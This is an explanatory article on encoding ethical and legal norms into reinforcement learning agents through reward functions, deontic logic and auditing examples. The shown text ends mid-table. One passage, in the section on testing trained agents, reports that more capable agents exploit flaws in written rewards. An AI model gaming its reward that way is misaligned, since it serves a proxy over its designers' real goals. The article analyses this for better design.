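# Encoding ethical and legal norms for autonomous agents: ethical utility functions, punishments and transparency

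## Reward functions, norms and the agents they are meant to govern

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots and programs that play video games. People expect agents that work among them to follow the rules that bind everyone else, from traffic law to ordinary moral prohibitions, which philosophers and lawyers call norms. Machine ethics, the field that tries to build norms into automated systems, borrows many of its techniques from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward and punishment. The designer assigns a negative number to an act that breaks a norm, and the agent learns to avoid the act because doing so increases its total reward. A designer can also store the norms in machine-readable form outside the trained part of the agent and have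 a logic program work out which actions comply.

### Reinforcement learning in one example

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, use a small scenario called the public civility game. An agent walking from home to work finds garbage blocking its way. It can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but hurts any pedestrian standing where it lands, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer.

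A state is a description of the situation at one moment, here the positions of the two walkers and the garbage. An action is something the agent can do in that state. Each action brings a reward, which is a number that may be negative. The rule that produces this number is the reward function, which much of this literature calls a utility function. In the civility game, the agent receives 20 when it is at its destination and −1 otherwise, so delay lowers its total reward.

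The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, not just its next reward, and later rewards count for less. A discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ, multiplies each reward once for every step the agent waits for it. Suppose that γ is 0.9, that the other pedestrian is standing where the garbage would land, and that the agent gets to work in five moves if it throws the garbage and seven if it detours to the bin. Throwing the garbage earns four rewards of −1 and then the 20, for a discounted total of about 9.7. Using the bin earns six rewards of −1 and then the 20, which comes to about 5.9 after discounting. These totals are Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and then follows its policy, its learned rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy always picks the action with the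 highest Q-value, which here is throwing the garbage at the pedestrian.

An untrained agent does not know its Q-values. In Q-learning, the method behind most of the experiments described below, it starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a is the action, R is the reward function, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, where the new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. If every estimate starts at zero and α is 0.5, a first step with a reward of −1 changes the Q-value for that step to −0.5. During training the agent sometimes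 acts at random, so that it also tries actions that don't have the highest current Q-value.

### Two objectives instead of one

The rewards of 20 and −1 do not account for the pedestrian, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add a second reward function, which gives −1 for hitting someone with the garbage and +1 for putting it in the bin. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) call this kind of function an ethical utility function, which is a reward function, or part of one, whose numbers represent ethical, legal or social norms.

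Each action now has two Q-values, one for getting to work and one for civility, and the designer must decide how to combine them. The most common way is to multiply the civility value by a weight and add the two. In the example, the punishment for throwing arrives at once and counts in full. If the agent reaches the bin on its third move, discounting reduces the reward for using it to 0.81. With a weight of 1, throwing scores about 8.7 and the bin about 6.8, so the agent still throws. With a weight of 3, the scores are 6.7 and 8.4, so it walks to the bin, even though the norm and the penalty are the same. Alternatively, the designer can rank the objectives, so that the agent first shortlists the actions that do best on the norm objective and then chooses among them by the task objective alone.

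The systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) found that most researchers in the field use either multi-objective training of this kind or inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. Recent work uses more than two objectives. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, treat each norm as a separate objective and rank the norms by importance. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, train an agent with the values of safety, achievement and comfort, and its behaviour changes with the order of those values.

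Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues divide the designer's work into two steps. Reward specification means deciding which actions in which states earn a reward or punishment, and of what size, such as −1 for the throw. Ethical embedding means building those rewards into the agent's learning environment so that any agent that maximises the combined total also behaves ethically, for example by choosing a weight of 3 rather than 1. By their definition, an ethical policy never incurs a punishment for breaking a norm and collects as much reward for praiseworthy acts as it can. Among ethical policies, the designer wants the one that does the original task best.

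They prove that a suitable weight exists whenever at least one ethical policy exists. This guarantee covers only the embedding. If the designer has put the −1 in the wrong place, even a sound embedding will produce an agent that reliably avoids the wrong thing. For this reason, Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, works mainly on reward specification, and remarks that earlier papers gave little explanation of how or why rewards were assigned.

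### What norms consist of

The civility game contains a single prohibition, but designers usually face rules more like those in traffic law. Neufeld uses the rule that a driver may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. Analysing such a rule is a task for deontic logic, the branch of logic concerned with obligation, prohibition and permission.

"Do not proceed at a red light" is a regulative norm, one that obliges, forbids or permits. Most regulative norms are conditional. Logicians write O(p | q) for "p is obligatory when q holds" and F(p | q) for "p is forbidden when q holds", and treat a prohibition of p as an obligation to refrain from p. An agent violates O(p | q) whenever q is true and p is not, so in principle one can check each pair of state and action separately for violations.

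"Turning right counts as proceeding" is a constitutive norm. It links a concrete act to the more abstract term used in the prohibition, but doesn't itself oblige or forbid anything. Without it, a program has no basis for applying the red-light rule to a car that turns right. Constitutive norms can depend on context. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives the example of leaving a shop with an unpaid item, which counts as stealing unless the person is the manager.

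Permissions can be weak or strong. A driver has weak permission to overtake on an open road if no norm forbids it. A strong permission is an explicit exception to a prohibition or obligation, such as "you may turn right at a red light if it is safe". Nobody can violate either kind of permission. A driver who waits at the red light, for example, has only chosen not to use the permission to turn.

Some norms also take priority over others. For example, a police officer's signal to drive on overrides a red light. A normative system consists of a set of norms, the definitions they rely on, and an order of priority among them.

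The parts have to be applied together to determine whether an action complies. If a car turns right at a red light with nothing near it, the prohibition applies because turning right counts as proceeding, but the turn is safe, so the strong permission lifts the prohibition and the car has complied. If a cyclist is half a metre from the car's path, the same turn is a violation, because another of Neufeld's definitions counts moving within one metre of another object as unsafe, and the permission no longer applies. A reward function has to return zero for the first turn and a penalty for the second. Normative systems can also include harder cases, such as duties that arise only once an agent has broken another norm, or situations in which every available action breaks one.

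### Ethical and legal norms together

Most of this work is about "ethical" agents, but its examples come from traffic law as often as from morals. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues defend this mixture by arguing that ethical and legal norms differ in their origin but not in their implications. A speed limit and the duty to keep a promise are both obligations that can have exceptions, and the same logic works for both, although only the speed limit is enacted by a parliament. In *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a doctoral thesis at TU Wien, Neufeld (2023) gives up the aim of building an ethical agent and aims instead for one that complies with whatever normative system its designers supply.

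There are reasons to doubt that this working assumption holds everywhere. Alcaraz points out that an agent either complies with a norm or does not, whereas much ethical judgement consists of compromise. On that view, it may be acceptable to balance an ethical score against success at the task, but an obligation is not negotiable in the same way. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues note that some acts, such as charity, are good without being obligatory, and a list of obligations and prohibitions has no place for them, which is why using the bin earns a separate +1. The assumption seems safe enough for working out whether an act violates a norm, but less so for deciding whether enough reward elsewhere may ever make up for a violation.

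### The Pac-Man tests

Many of the experiments use the arcade game Pac-Man. The player steers Pac-Man through a maze and wins by eating all the food pellets. The player earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for winning, and loses 1 for every move. Ghosts wander through the maze, and if Pac-Man collides with one, the player loses the game and 500 points. But when Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and eating a scared ghost earns 200 points.

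*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018) introduced the rule that Pac-Man should not eat ghosts, only to demonstrate a constraint that conflicts with the score. Neufeld adopted the rule, nicknamed it "vegan" Pac-Man, and tested it in two versions of the game.

| | Small game | Large game |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5 × 3 | 20 × 11 |
| Ghosts | 1 | 2 |
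| Food pellets | 11 | 97 |
| Highest score without eating ghosts | 599 | 1370 |
| Highest score with ghosts eaten | 799 | 2170 |
| Games won, agent trained on score alone | 68.5% | 90.9% |
| Average score of that agent | 441.71 | 1607.6 |
| Ghosts it ate per game | 0.851 | 1.74 |

The maximum scores follow from the rules. In the small game, eleven pellets and a win make 610 points, minus one point for each of eleven moves. In the large game, the 800-point difference comes entirely from four ghosts worth 200 points each, two for each of the maze's two power pellets. The averages come from 1,000 test games, after 9,000 training games in the small maze and 250 in the large.

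The two versions also differ in how the agent stores what it has learned. The small maze has few enough states for a table with one Q-value for each state and action. The large maze has too many states for a table, so the agent estimates Q-values from a few features, such as the distance to the nearest pellet and the number of ghosts one step away.

The ghost rule is a good stand-in for a norm because obeying it lowers the player's score and violations are easy to count. A rule against running into ordinary ghosts would test nothing, since the scoring already penalizes that. But a well-trained player gains points by eating scared ghosts, much as a late driver gains time by running a red light. A second agent that Neufeld trained in the large maze gives a rough idea of how many points are lost by leaving the ghosts alone. Its features did not distinguish scared ghosts from ordinary ones, so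 it avoided them all without following any norm. It won 90.5% of its games, about as often as the agent that ate ghosts, but averaged 1208 points, some 400 fewer.

Even this small rule also needs constitutive norms. Pac-Man can move north, south, east or west, or stop, and none of these actions is called "eat". A designer has to specify that moving north counts as eating a ghost when a scared ghost is within reach in that direction, and likewise for the other actions.

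Pac-Man can show whether an agent keeps to a rule that works against its score, but it is not a moral test. *Policy Orchestration* offered its rule against eating ghosts only as a demonstration. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes calling a policy that spares the ghosts "ethical" as a temptation.

Even here the designer has three jobs. The first is to decide when to punish, that is, which moves in which states count as eating a ghost once the definitions and any exceptions have been applied. The second is to decide how much to punish, given that eating a ghost earns 200 points. The third is to be able to show which norm was applied to a move when somebody later asks why Pac-Man did or did not turn away from a ghost. A table of Q-values does not record this.

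## Why a hand-written ethical utility function is hard to audit

To audit an ethical utility function is to work out from its numbers which norms the agent is following and what it will do when those norms cost it something. Take an invented delivery robot whose designers have written four numbers:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completing a delivery | +100 |
| Each second that passes | −1 |
| Crossing the road on red | −40 |
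| Hitting a person | −500 |

Most people would rank these events the same way, with hitting a person worst by far. But the robot maximizes the sum of their utilities, so any two utilities also set the rate at which it will trade one event for the other.

### Auditing a delivery robot

Each second deducts 1 point from the robot's score and crossing on red deducts 40, so crossing on red raises the score whenever it saves more than 40 seconds. The trips are short, so these calculations ignore discounting. If the wait is 50 seconds, the robot crosses and gains 10 points. Hitting someone deducts 500 points, so a chance p of doing so deducts 500p on average. The robot will therefore take a shortcut that saves 10 seconds as long as p is below 10/500, or 2%. A robot that took fifty such shortcuts a day at just under that risk would hit somebody about once a day.

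Nobody wrote down either of these rules, and the designers would probably reject both if they saw them in words. Together, the rules make the robot cross on red when the seconds saved exceed 40 + 500p, where p is the risk to pedestrians, so it will accept a risk of up to 10% to avoid a 90-second wait.

Changing one number also changes rules that seem unrelated to it. Suppose customers complain about slow deliveries and the company raises the penalty for each second of delay from 1 to 2. The robot will now cross on red if it would otherwise wait more than 20 seconds, and it will accept up to a 4% chance of hitting someone to save 10 seconds, although the entries for red lights and people are unchanged. The robot also ignores any event missing from the table, which has no entry for running over a dog, so it will run one over to save a single second.

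Another way to test the function is to let the robot stay at the depot for 0 points. It will then refuse any delivery that takes more than 100 seconds. The robot will accept a 40-second delivery, worth 60 points, even with a one-in-ten chance of hitting someone, because that risk lowers the expected score by only 50 points.

### The transparency objection

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, criticized using rewards inferred from human behaviour to make agents ethical. They argue that simple models of behaviour cannot capture everything ethical judgement involves, including how norms extend over time and what would have happened otherwise. They also argue that people and machines can reason together about morals only if the machine represents its norms explicitly. Neufeld reports their argument that a fault in an ethical utility function is difficult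 or impossible to find by examining only the Q-values and the policy. Arnold and colleagues also hold that utility functions cannot reproduce a legal framework.

Neufeld extends the objection to reward functions that designers write by hand. For any decision an agent makes, people should ideally be able to recover which obligations, prohibitions and permissions were in force and how they led to a verdict. Neufeld turns this into three questions about a decision:

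1. Can we judge whether it complied?
2. Can we extract the normative system on which that judgement rests?
3. Can we show the reasoning that led to the judgement?

Suppose a delivery robot crosses on red and a resident complains. The log shows a reward of −40, but an auditor cannot conclude from this that the robot broke a rule. The reward table has no exceptions, so the log would show the same −40 if a police officer had waved the robot across. The auditor also cannot tell whether the −40 stands for traffic law, company policy or a rough allowance for danger. The only reasoning on record is that crossing had a higher total than waiting, which explains why the robot crossed but does not show whether it was allowed to.

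Being able to explain a decision matters most after something has gone wrong. Neufeld describes "normative troubleshooting", in which engineers recreate the conditions of a decision they know to be a violation and look at what the norms implied. Engineers who have only a reward function can also recreate the conditions, but they only get the same number again.

### Numbers without stated reasons

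Unexplained values already appear in early work on ethical reinforcement learning. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, describe the Burning Room problem, in which a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. If there is a fire, the short route leads through it, and the robot burns with a probability of 0.7. The long route is safe for the robot, but the delay means that the object burns with a probability of 0.05. The robot does not know whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot, but it can ask.

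The utility function assigns 10 to bringing the object out by the short way and 6 to bringing it out by the long way. It assigns −10 to losing the object and −0.5 to asking. Losing the robot is assigned −20 if the owner cares more about the robot and −5 if the owner cares more about the object. Abel and colleagues say that the agent prefers to receive the object earlier, which explains why 10 is more than 6, but they do not explain the sizes of the values. Neufeld calls the values seemingly arbitrary.

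The sizes of the rewards determine what the robot does. In a fire, the long way is worth 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 10, or 5.2 points. If the owner cares more about the robot, and a robot lost in the fire earns nothing for the object, the short way is better when the chance of losing the robot is below 16%. If the robot still earns its 10 points when it burns but the object survives, the limit is 24%. Nobody wrote down either limit, and the list of rewards does not show which one applies.

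The published totals do not settle whether a burnt robot gets credit for the object either. If the owner cares more about the robot, Abel and colleagues value the short way at −11 (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20), which gives no credit. If the owner cares more about the object, they value it at 6.5 (10 − 0.7 × 5), which gives full credit. Without that credit, the second total would be −0.5, and the long way would be better whatever the owner cared about. The robot would then have no reason to ask, though the example is meant to show a robot that sensibly asks first. Their total for the long way, 5.7, also leaves out the 10 points for losing the object. Such slips are easy to make and hard to notice, even with six numbers and a handful of states. Abel and colleagues list interpretability as an open problem, and knew of no algorithm that could express an agent's predictions and values in compact, understandable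 words.

Later papers often leave the ethical basis unstated as well. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* found that most of the papers it covered did not state their ethics specification explicitly. It had to infer one, and classed a paper as consequentialist (judging acts by their results) if the paper did not mention codified rules or norms.

Designers can also state their reasons clearly and then combine them into a single number that no longer shows them. In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) simulate agents that gather berries in a society where some have access to more than others. After each act, an agent measures the change in total well-being for utilitarianism, in the well-being of the worst-off member for maximin, and in the distance from equal shares for egalitarianism. For each principle, the agent gives itself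 a sanction, a number that depends on whether that measure improved, worsened or stayed the same. It then averages the sanctions and adds the result to its ordinary reward.

An auditor can read the formula for each of the three principles and know what the designers meant by it, but averaging the sanctions can hide how each principle judged an act. Suppose an improvement earns a sanction of 1 and a deterioration −1. An act that raises the total, makes the worst-off agent still worse off and leaves equality unchanged then averages 0, the same as an act that affects nobody. Societies of agents that used the average had the lowest inequality of the five kinds tested, slightly below that of purely egalitarian agents, and survived the longest. This is evidence that the mixture works in that simulation, but it doesn't explain why an agent took a particular berry. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention other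 ways to combine the sanctions, such as making the result negative whenever any one of them is. That would change which acts the agent learns to avoid without changing any of the three principles.

### Different norms behind the same numbers

Two designers can start from different norms and arrive at the same reward function. "Vegan" Pac-Man has one regulative norm, a prohibition on eating ghosts. Neufeld also defines a "benevolent" Pac-Man, whose one regulative norm is an obligation to be benevolent. Under two constitutive norms, eating a ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person counts as not being benevolent. Both systems therefore forbid the same moves, and anyone who turned them into reward functions with the same penalty would get the same numbers.

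The difference appears when the game changes, for example when a shopkeeper is added to the maze. The vegan norm does not apply to him. Under the benevolent system, somebody has to decide whether eating a shopkeeper counts as eating a person, and if it does, the existing norms already forbid it. A designer who inherits only the penalty cannot tell which of these two cases applies.

Exceptions can disappear from the reward function in the same way. Neufeld builds a "vegetarian" Pac-Man, which must not eat the blue ghost but may eat the orange one, in two ways. The first deletes the definition under which eating the orange ghost counts as eating a ghost. The second keeps that definition and adds a strong permission to eat the orange ghost. In both cases, the reward function penalizes eating the blue ghost but not the orange one.

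The delivery robot's −40 is ambiguous for the same reason. Designers who want the robot to obey traffic signals expect it to wait at an empty crossing, but designers who only want it to avoid endangering people may be happy for it to cross.

### What a trained policy keeps

A trained agent retains even less than the reward function contains, because a Q-value is a total without a breakdown.

Suppose the delivery robot is at the kerb, 20 seconds from its destination, and the light will stay red for another 50 seconds. Waiting has a total of 100 − 70 = 30. Crossing at once has a total of 100 − 20 − 40 = 40, where the last 40 is the penalty for crossing on red, so the robot crosses. A second robot stands at the same kerb, but its designers forgot to include a penalty for crossing on red. If it crosses now, it has an 8% chance of hitting someone, which carries a penalty of 500, and we assume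 it completes the delivery in any case. Its total for crossing is 100 − 20 − 0.08 × 500 = 40. Both robots therefore have Q-values of 40 for crossing and 30 for waiting, and both cross. Neither the Q-values nor the behaviour shows which robot accepted a pedestrian's risk of injury and which accepted only the penalty for a traffic offence.

Neufeld and colleagues make the same complaint about reinforcement learning in general, which does not explain why a policy complies with a norm or violates it. They add that once designers embed norms in the learning process, they have to retrain the agent from scratch every time they change one. An auditor who finds a fault therefore can't simply correct the entry and leave the rest of the policy alone. Some designs, such as the one in *Policy Orchestration*, are a little more open because an observer can see when the agent switches between an ordinary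 policy and one that respects the constraint. Neufeld acknowledges this but points out that the constrained policy is as opaque as any other.

### Errors in published driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for mistakes in reward design in 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten in detail. Only one of the ten thoroughly described the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end a drive and the length of a time step. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to ask the authors for the missing details.

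They devised eight checks, and one of the simplest compares two outcomes that nearly everyone would rank the same way. In one, the car drives until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Nine of the reward functions allowed this calculation, and seven of those gave the crash a higher total reward than staying parked.

A further check measures how much risk a reward function tolerates. Write G for the total reward of a drive, and find the probability p of a successful trip at which going out and staying parked are equally good:

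G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Suppose that staying parked scores 0, a successful trip 100 and a trip with a crash −900. Then p, the probability of success at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score, is 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. If a trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 95 kilometres, and driving any car safer than that has a higher expected score than leaving it parked. The 2% limit for the delivery robot comes from the same calculation, with waiting as the safe choice and hurrying as the risky one.

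Knox and colleagues compared the results with police-reported crashes in the United States. None of the nine reward functions required the car to drive more safely than a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17. A car could pass the strictest one while crashing 2,000 times as often as their estimate for such a driver. The estimate is rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. One of the nine functions came from a racing video game, and they say it should not be judged by real-world standards.

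One practical argument for small crash penalties is that a car that has barely learned to drive will crash often, and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper size as the car improves. The finished reward function then reflects the tolerance for risk that people want.

Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide the agent towards helpful behaviour rather than to measure the outcome. Some rewarded the car for keeping to the centre of its lane, and one penalized changing lanes. Such rewards and penalties can backfire. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The usual advice, which Knox and colleagues endorse, is to specify outcomes and let the agent learn how to achieve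 them.

This advice is hard to apply to norms because many of them govern conduct rather than outcomes. Knox and colleagues count obeying the law among the things a driving reward may have to measure. If the delivery company cares about obeying signals for its own sake, the −40 belongs in the table. If the designers added it only because robots that cross on red tend to hit people, it is a shaping reward. In that case it also penalizes the same danger twice, since the −500 already covers collisions, and Knox and colleagues list such overlaps as a warning sign. An auditor can't tell which is the case without knowing why the designers included the penalty.

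Eight sets of authors told Knox and colleagues that they had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little emphasis on the design phase in autonomous driving. It also points out that good driving depends on the region, the weather and the kind of road, so a reward function that passes an audit in one setting may fail in another.

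### How experts choose the numbers

Trial and error is common outside driving too. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. They then observed 30 people at work, most of them doctoral students. All 30 had used reinforcement learning in research or taken a course that covered it in depth.

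The participants had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. The participants wrote reward functions by assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, so these functions were no longer than the delivery robot's. Assigning 1 to both combinations without hunger and 0 to the other two would have been correct.

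Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. The best policy under their numbers did worse at keeping the agent fed than the best policy under the correct solution. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these numbers is to drink forever and never eat, even though they seem to rank the situations sensibly. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on most steps, while one that walks to the food risks becoming thirsty on the way.

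Booth and colleagues trace such errors to the habit of choosing numbers by how good each state is in itself. In the recorded sessions, 83% of the participants did this, and only 30% remarked that rewards accumulate. A designer of the delivery robot could easily do the same. Thinking that waiting at a red light deserves some credit, the designer might award 2 points for each second of waiting. After the time penalty, the robot would gain 1 point per second, so standing at red lights for 100 seconds would earn as much as completing a delivery.

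The study also found that one cannot judge a reward function apart from the learning method. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions for the same game under different settings of Q-learning, and the rankings showed little or no correlation. One function kept the agent fed for a total of 5,000 to 20,000 steps over training with a discount factor of 0.99, and for 87,000 to 102,000 steps with a factor of 0.8. Participants made this mistake too. Of the 22 who tried several functions and ended with one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had earlier discarded one that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

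This evidence comes from a single small game, and none of the rewards had ethical content. If anything, the participants had an easier job than the designer of an ethical utility function, because they knew exactly what counted as success and could compare their agent's score with it. Booth and colleagues note that such a measure is hard to specify for many tasks, and a designer who wants a robot to be considerate usually has no agreed score to check against.

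### Reading, testing and separating the values

An auditor can still read a hand-written reward function. Working out the 40-second rule and the 2% risk took a few lines of arithmetic, and the company could correct them before the robot left the depot. Most of the checks by Knox and colleagues also need no trained agent. Arnold and colleagues' objection to rewards inferred from behaviour is therefore weaker against a short, hand-written table.

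How much an auditor can learn from reading a table of rewards depends on its length. Four numbers make six pairs to compare and twenty make 190, not counting rewards that apply only under certain conditions. The table also doesn't show why the designers chose each number. They could write a reason beside each one, and probably should, but the learning algorithm doesn't use such notes, and nothing ensures that they stay accurate when someone later adjusts the numbers to make the robot faster.

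Testing the trained agent helps find errors that nobody noticed on paper, provided the tests are hard enough. In the grid world, 83% of the submitted reward functions worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% worked when they were at opposite ends. Whether a flaw shows up also depends on the agent's ability. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that more capable agents often earned more of the written reward while doing worse by the true objective, and that in some cases behaviour changed abruptly past a threshold of capability. A robot may therefore pass every test and start to exploit a flaw in its rewards only after its makers make it more capable.

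Another reply is to stop adding everything into one total. Under reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each part of the reward and combines them only when it chooses an action. The two robots at the kerb, which had identical totals, then look quite different:

| | Delivery and time | Red lights | Hitting people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First robot, crossing | 80 | −40 | 0 | 40 |
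| Second robot, crossing | 80 | 0 | −40 | 40 |
| Either robot, waiting | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

An auditor can now see that the first robot crossed because saving 50 seconds outweighed the penalty for a traffic offence. For the second robot, dividing the expected penalty of 40 by the full penalty of 500 recovers the 8% risk. Discounting makes this calculation less exact, because a likely violation far in the future can have the same discounted value as an unlikely one now. Multi-objective training already separates the task from the norms, so it provides some of this information without extra work. An agent with a separate objective for each norm would provide a column for each.

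The columns show which part of the reward decided a choice, which is enough to explain some choices well, but they do not show how a norm came to apply. A zero under "red lights" may mean that the light was green, or that it was red and a strong permission lifted the prohibition. No column records that turning right counts as proceeding, or that a police officer's signal took priority over the light. Separate values therefore help answer Neufeld's first question and, if each norm has its own column, part of the second, but not the third. Neufeld accepts that not much can be done about the lack of transparency in ethical utility functions, even when a logic program decides which actions to punish. Designers who want a record of the reasoning have to keep it elsewhere, for example in a normative layer, a separate component that holds the written norms and derives from them which actions comply.

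## Deciding when a punishment is due

Before a designer can punish a violation, a person or program has to recognise it. A right turn on red can be lawful or unlawful depending on the circumstances, so the training program needs a verdict on every action the agent tries in every state it reaches. The designer can list the offending events by hand, infer them from human behaviour, translate rules about sequences of events into automata, or write the norms down and have a logic program derive each verdict.

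### Listing events by hand

Neufeld notes that much of the literature relies on hand-written reward functions. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* counted 22 papers that changed the reward function and only eight that changed the policy.

A list works well if the norm names something the program can detect directly. A speed limit of 50 km/h needs one line of code. The red-light rule needs more. If the program detects three yes-or-no facts (whether the light is red or green, whether there is an object within a metre in the car's path, and whether a police officer is signalling it to go), and the car can wait, drive on or turn right, there are 8 states and 24 pairs of state and action. A designer could mark those one by one. With ten such facts there are 3,072 pairs, and with twenty there are more than three million.

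Three million pairs are too many to mark individually, so the designer writes conditions such as "punish a right turn on red if an object is within a metre". For each new exception, the designer must then find and change every condition it affects. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues avoid some of this work by calculating penalties from stated norms, but Neufeld points out that the obligations and prohibitions in their fullest framework are unconditional. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also leave open how norms might interact, and the red-light rule depends on both conditions and interactions between norms.

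### Learning norms from behaviour

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, observe that nobody can specify every ethical and unethical scenario. As Neufeld describes it, their method uses data on what people do while pursuing all sorts of goals to shape the policy the agent learns for its own task. Similarly, a program could try to learn the rule for turning right on red by watching drivers, most of whom follow it but could not write it out in full. The developer never has to define ethical behaviour, but has to assume that the people in the data mostly behaved well.

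*Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu and colleagues, 2019), the later version of *Policy Orchestration*, uses demonstrations that already respect the constraint. The agent learns a constrained policy from these by inverse reinforcement learning, and another component learns when to use this policy and when to use one that only maximizes the score.

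Learning from demonstrations is attractive because people can demonstrate norms they cannot put into words. Neufeld accepts that demonstrations might even teach an agent behaviour that depends on exceptions, but adds that nobody has shown this.

Behaviour rarely reveals a norm's exact limit. Suppose every driver in the data who turned right on red had at least 5 metres of clear space. The data then fit a limit of 1 metre, 3 metres or 5 metres equally well, so a program that learns from them cannot tell whether a turn with 2 metres of clear space breaks the norm.

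Scheutz and Little derive obligations from observed behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning, but Alcaraz objects that behaviour also reflects convenience and taste. People who take goods from a shop pay for them, and people going to the tenth floor take the lift. Both patterns are regular, but only the first reflects a norm. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* found the same confusion in published examples, including a robot chef that learns to cook what its owner likes. Alcaraz adds that if the environment has no meaningful labels, the extracted norms will mostly look like "if you visited state x, you ought to visit state y", which nobody can check.

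A given task may also have too few demonstrations, and Neufeld found no proposal for verifying that the demonstrations collected show ethical behaviour. Neufeld cites evidence that people hold autonomous agents to different standards from themselves. If so, even flawless human driving would be an imperfect guide to what people expect of a self-driving car.

Data may be better suited to the narrower task of finding exceptions to a norm. In part of Alcaraz's system, the user supplies the norm and an algorithm searches records of behaviour for circumstances in which the norm does not apply. The algorithm produces a graph of exceptions that a person can read and correct before any agent trains on it.

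### Automata built from temporal logic

Linear temporal logic describes sequences of states using operators such as G for "always", F for "eventually" and X for "in the next state". For example, G(¬danger) means that the agent never enters a dangerous area. An algorithm can turn such a formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the labels of each state the agent enters and tracks whether the sequence so far satisfies the formula. The designer can then base the penalties on the automaton states in which the sequence does not satisfy the formula.

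An automaton has a memory, which helps with a rule such as "come to a full stop before turning right on red". Most of the temporal-logic methods also come with a proof that the agent will satisfy the formula with the highest possible probability. The logic program described below judges each pair of state and action separately, so a designer who wants the stop-first rule has to add a label such as "has stopped". For the same reason, Neufeld deals only with maintenance obligations, which apply whenever their condition is true, such as wearing a helmet while cycling. Neufeld leaves out achievement obligations, such as going shopping at some point after your spouse asks you to.

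But before anyone can write a temporal formula, they have to work out from the norms which sequences comply. Temporal formulas are poorly suited to some exceptions and to duties that follow a violation, and even a simple definition can be translated incorrectly. Neufeld wrote an algorithm to derive the compliant sequences from the norms and tested it on a game in which a merchant crosses a forest collecting wood and ore. The merchant must be environmentally friendly, and cutting up a tree counts as deforestation unless the merchant has no wood yet.

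The formulas could refer only to states, so Neufeld expressed "cutting up a tree" as a change from being in a cell with a tree to being in a cell with wood. If wood already lies in the next cell, walking there produces the same change. A merchant who already carries wood would violate the formula by taking that step, although no tree is harmed. The formula doesn't mention deforestation or the environment, so a reader could not tell that the ban on walking there was a mistake.

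### The red-light rule in defeasible deontic logic

Neufeld's alternative is to keep the norms as separate rules and apply them afresh in each state. The rules are in defeasible deontic logic, a form of deontic logic in which further information can overturn a conclusion. It has three types of rule:

- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something defeats it.
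- A defeater (⇝) can block a conclusion but cannot establish one.

A C after the arrow marks a rule about what is the case, and an O marks one about what is obligatory. So O(¬proceed) means the car must not proceed. Neufeld states the red-light norms in words, and one way to write them in the logic is as follows:

| Rule | In words | In the logic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do not proceed on red | red ⇒O ¬proceed |
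| 2 | Turning right counts as proceeding | turn_right →C proceed |
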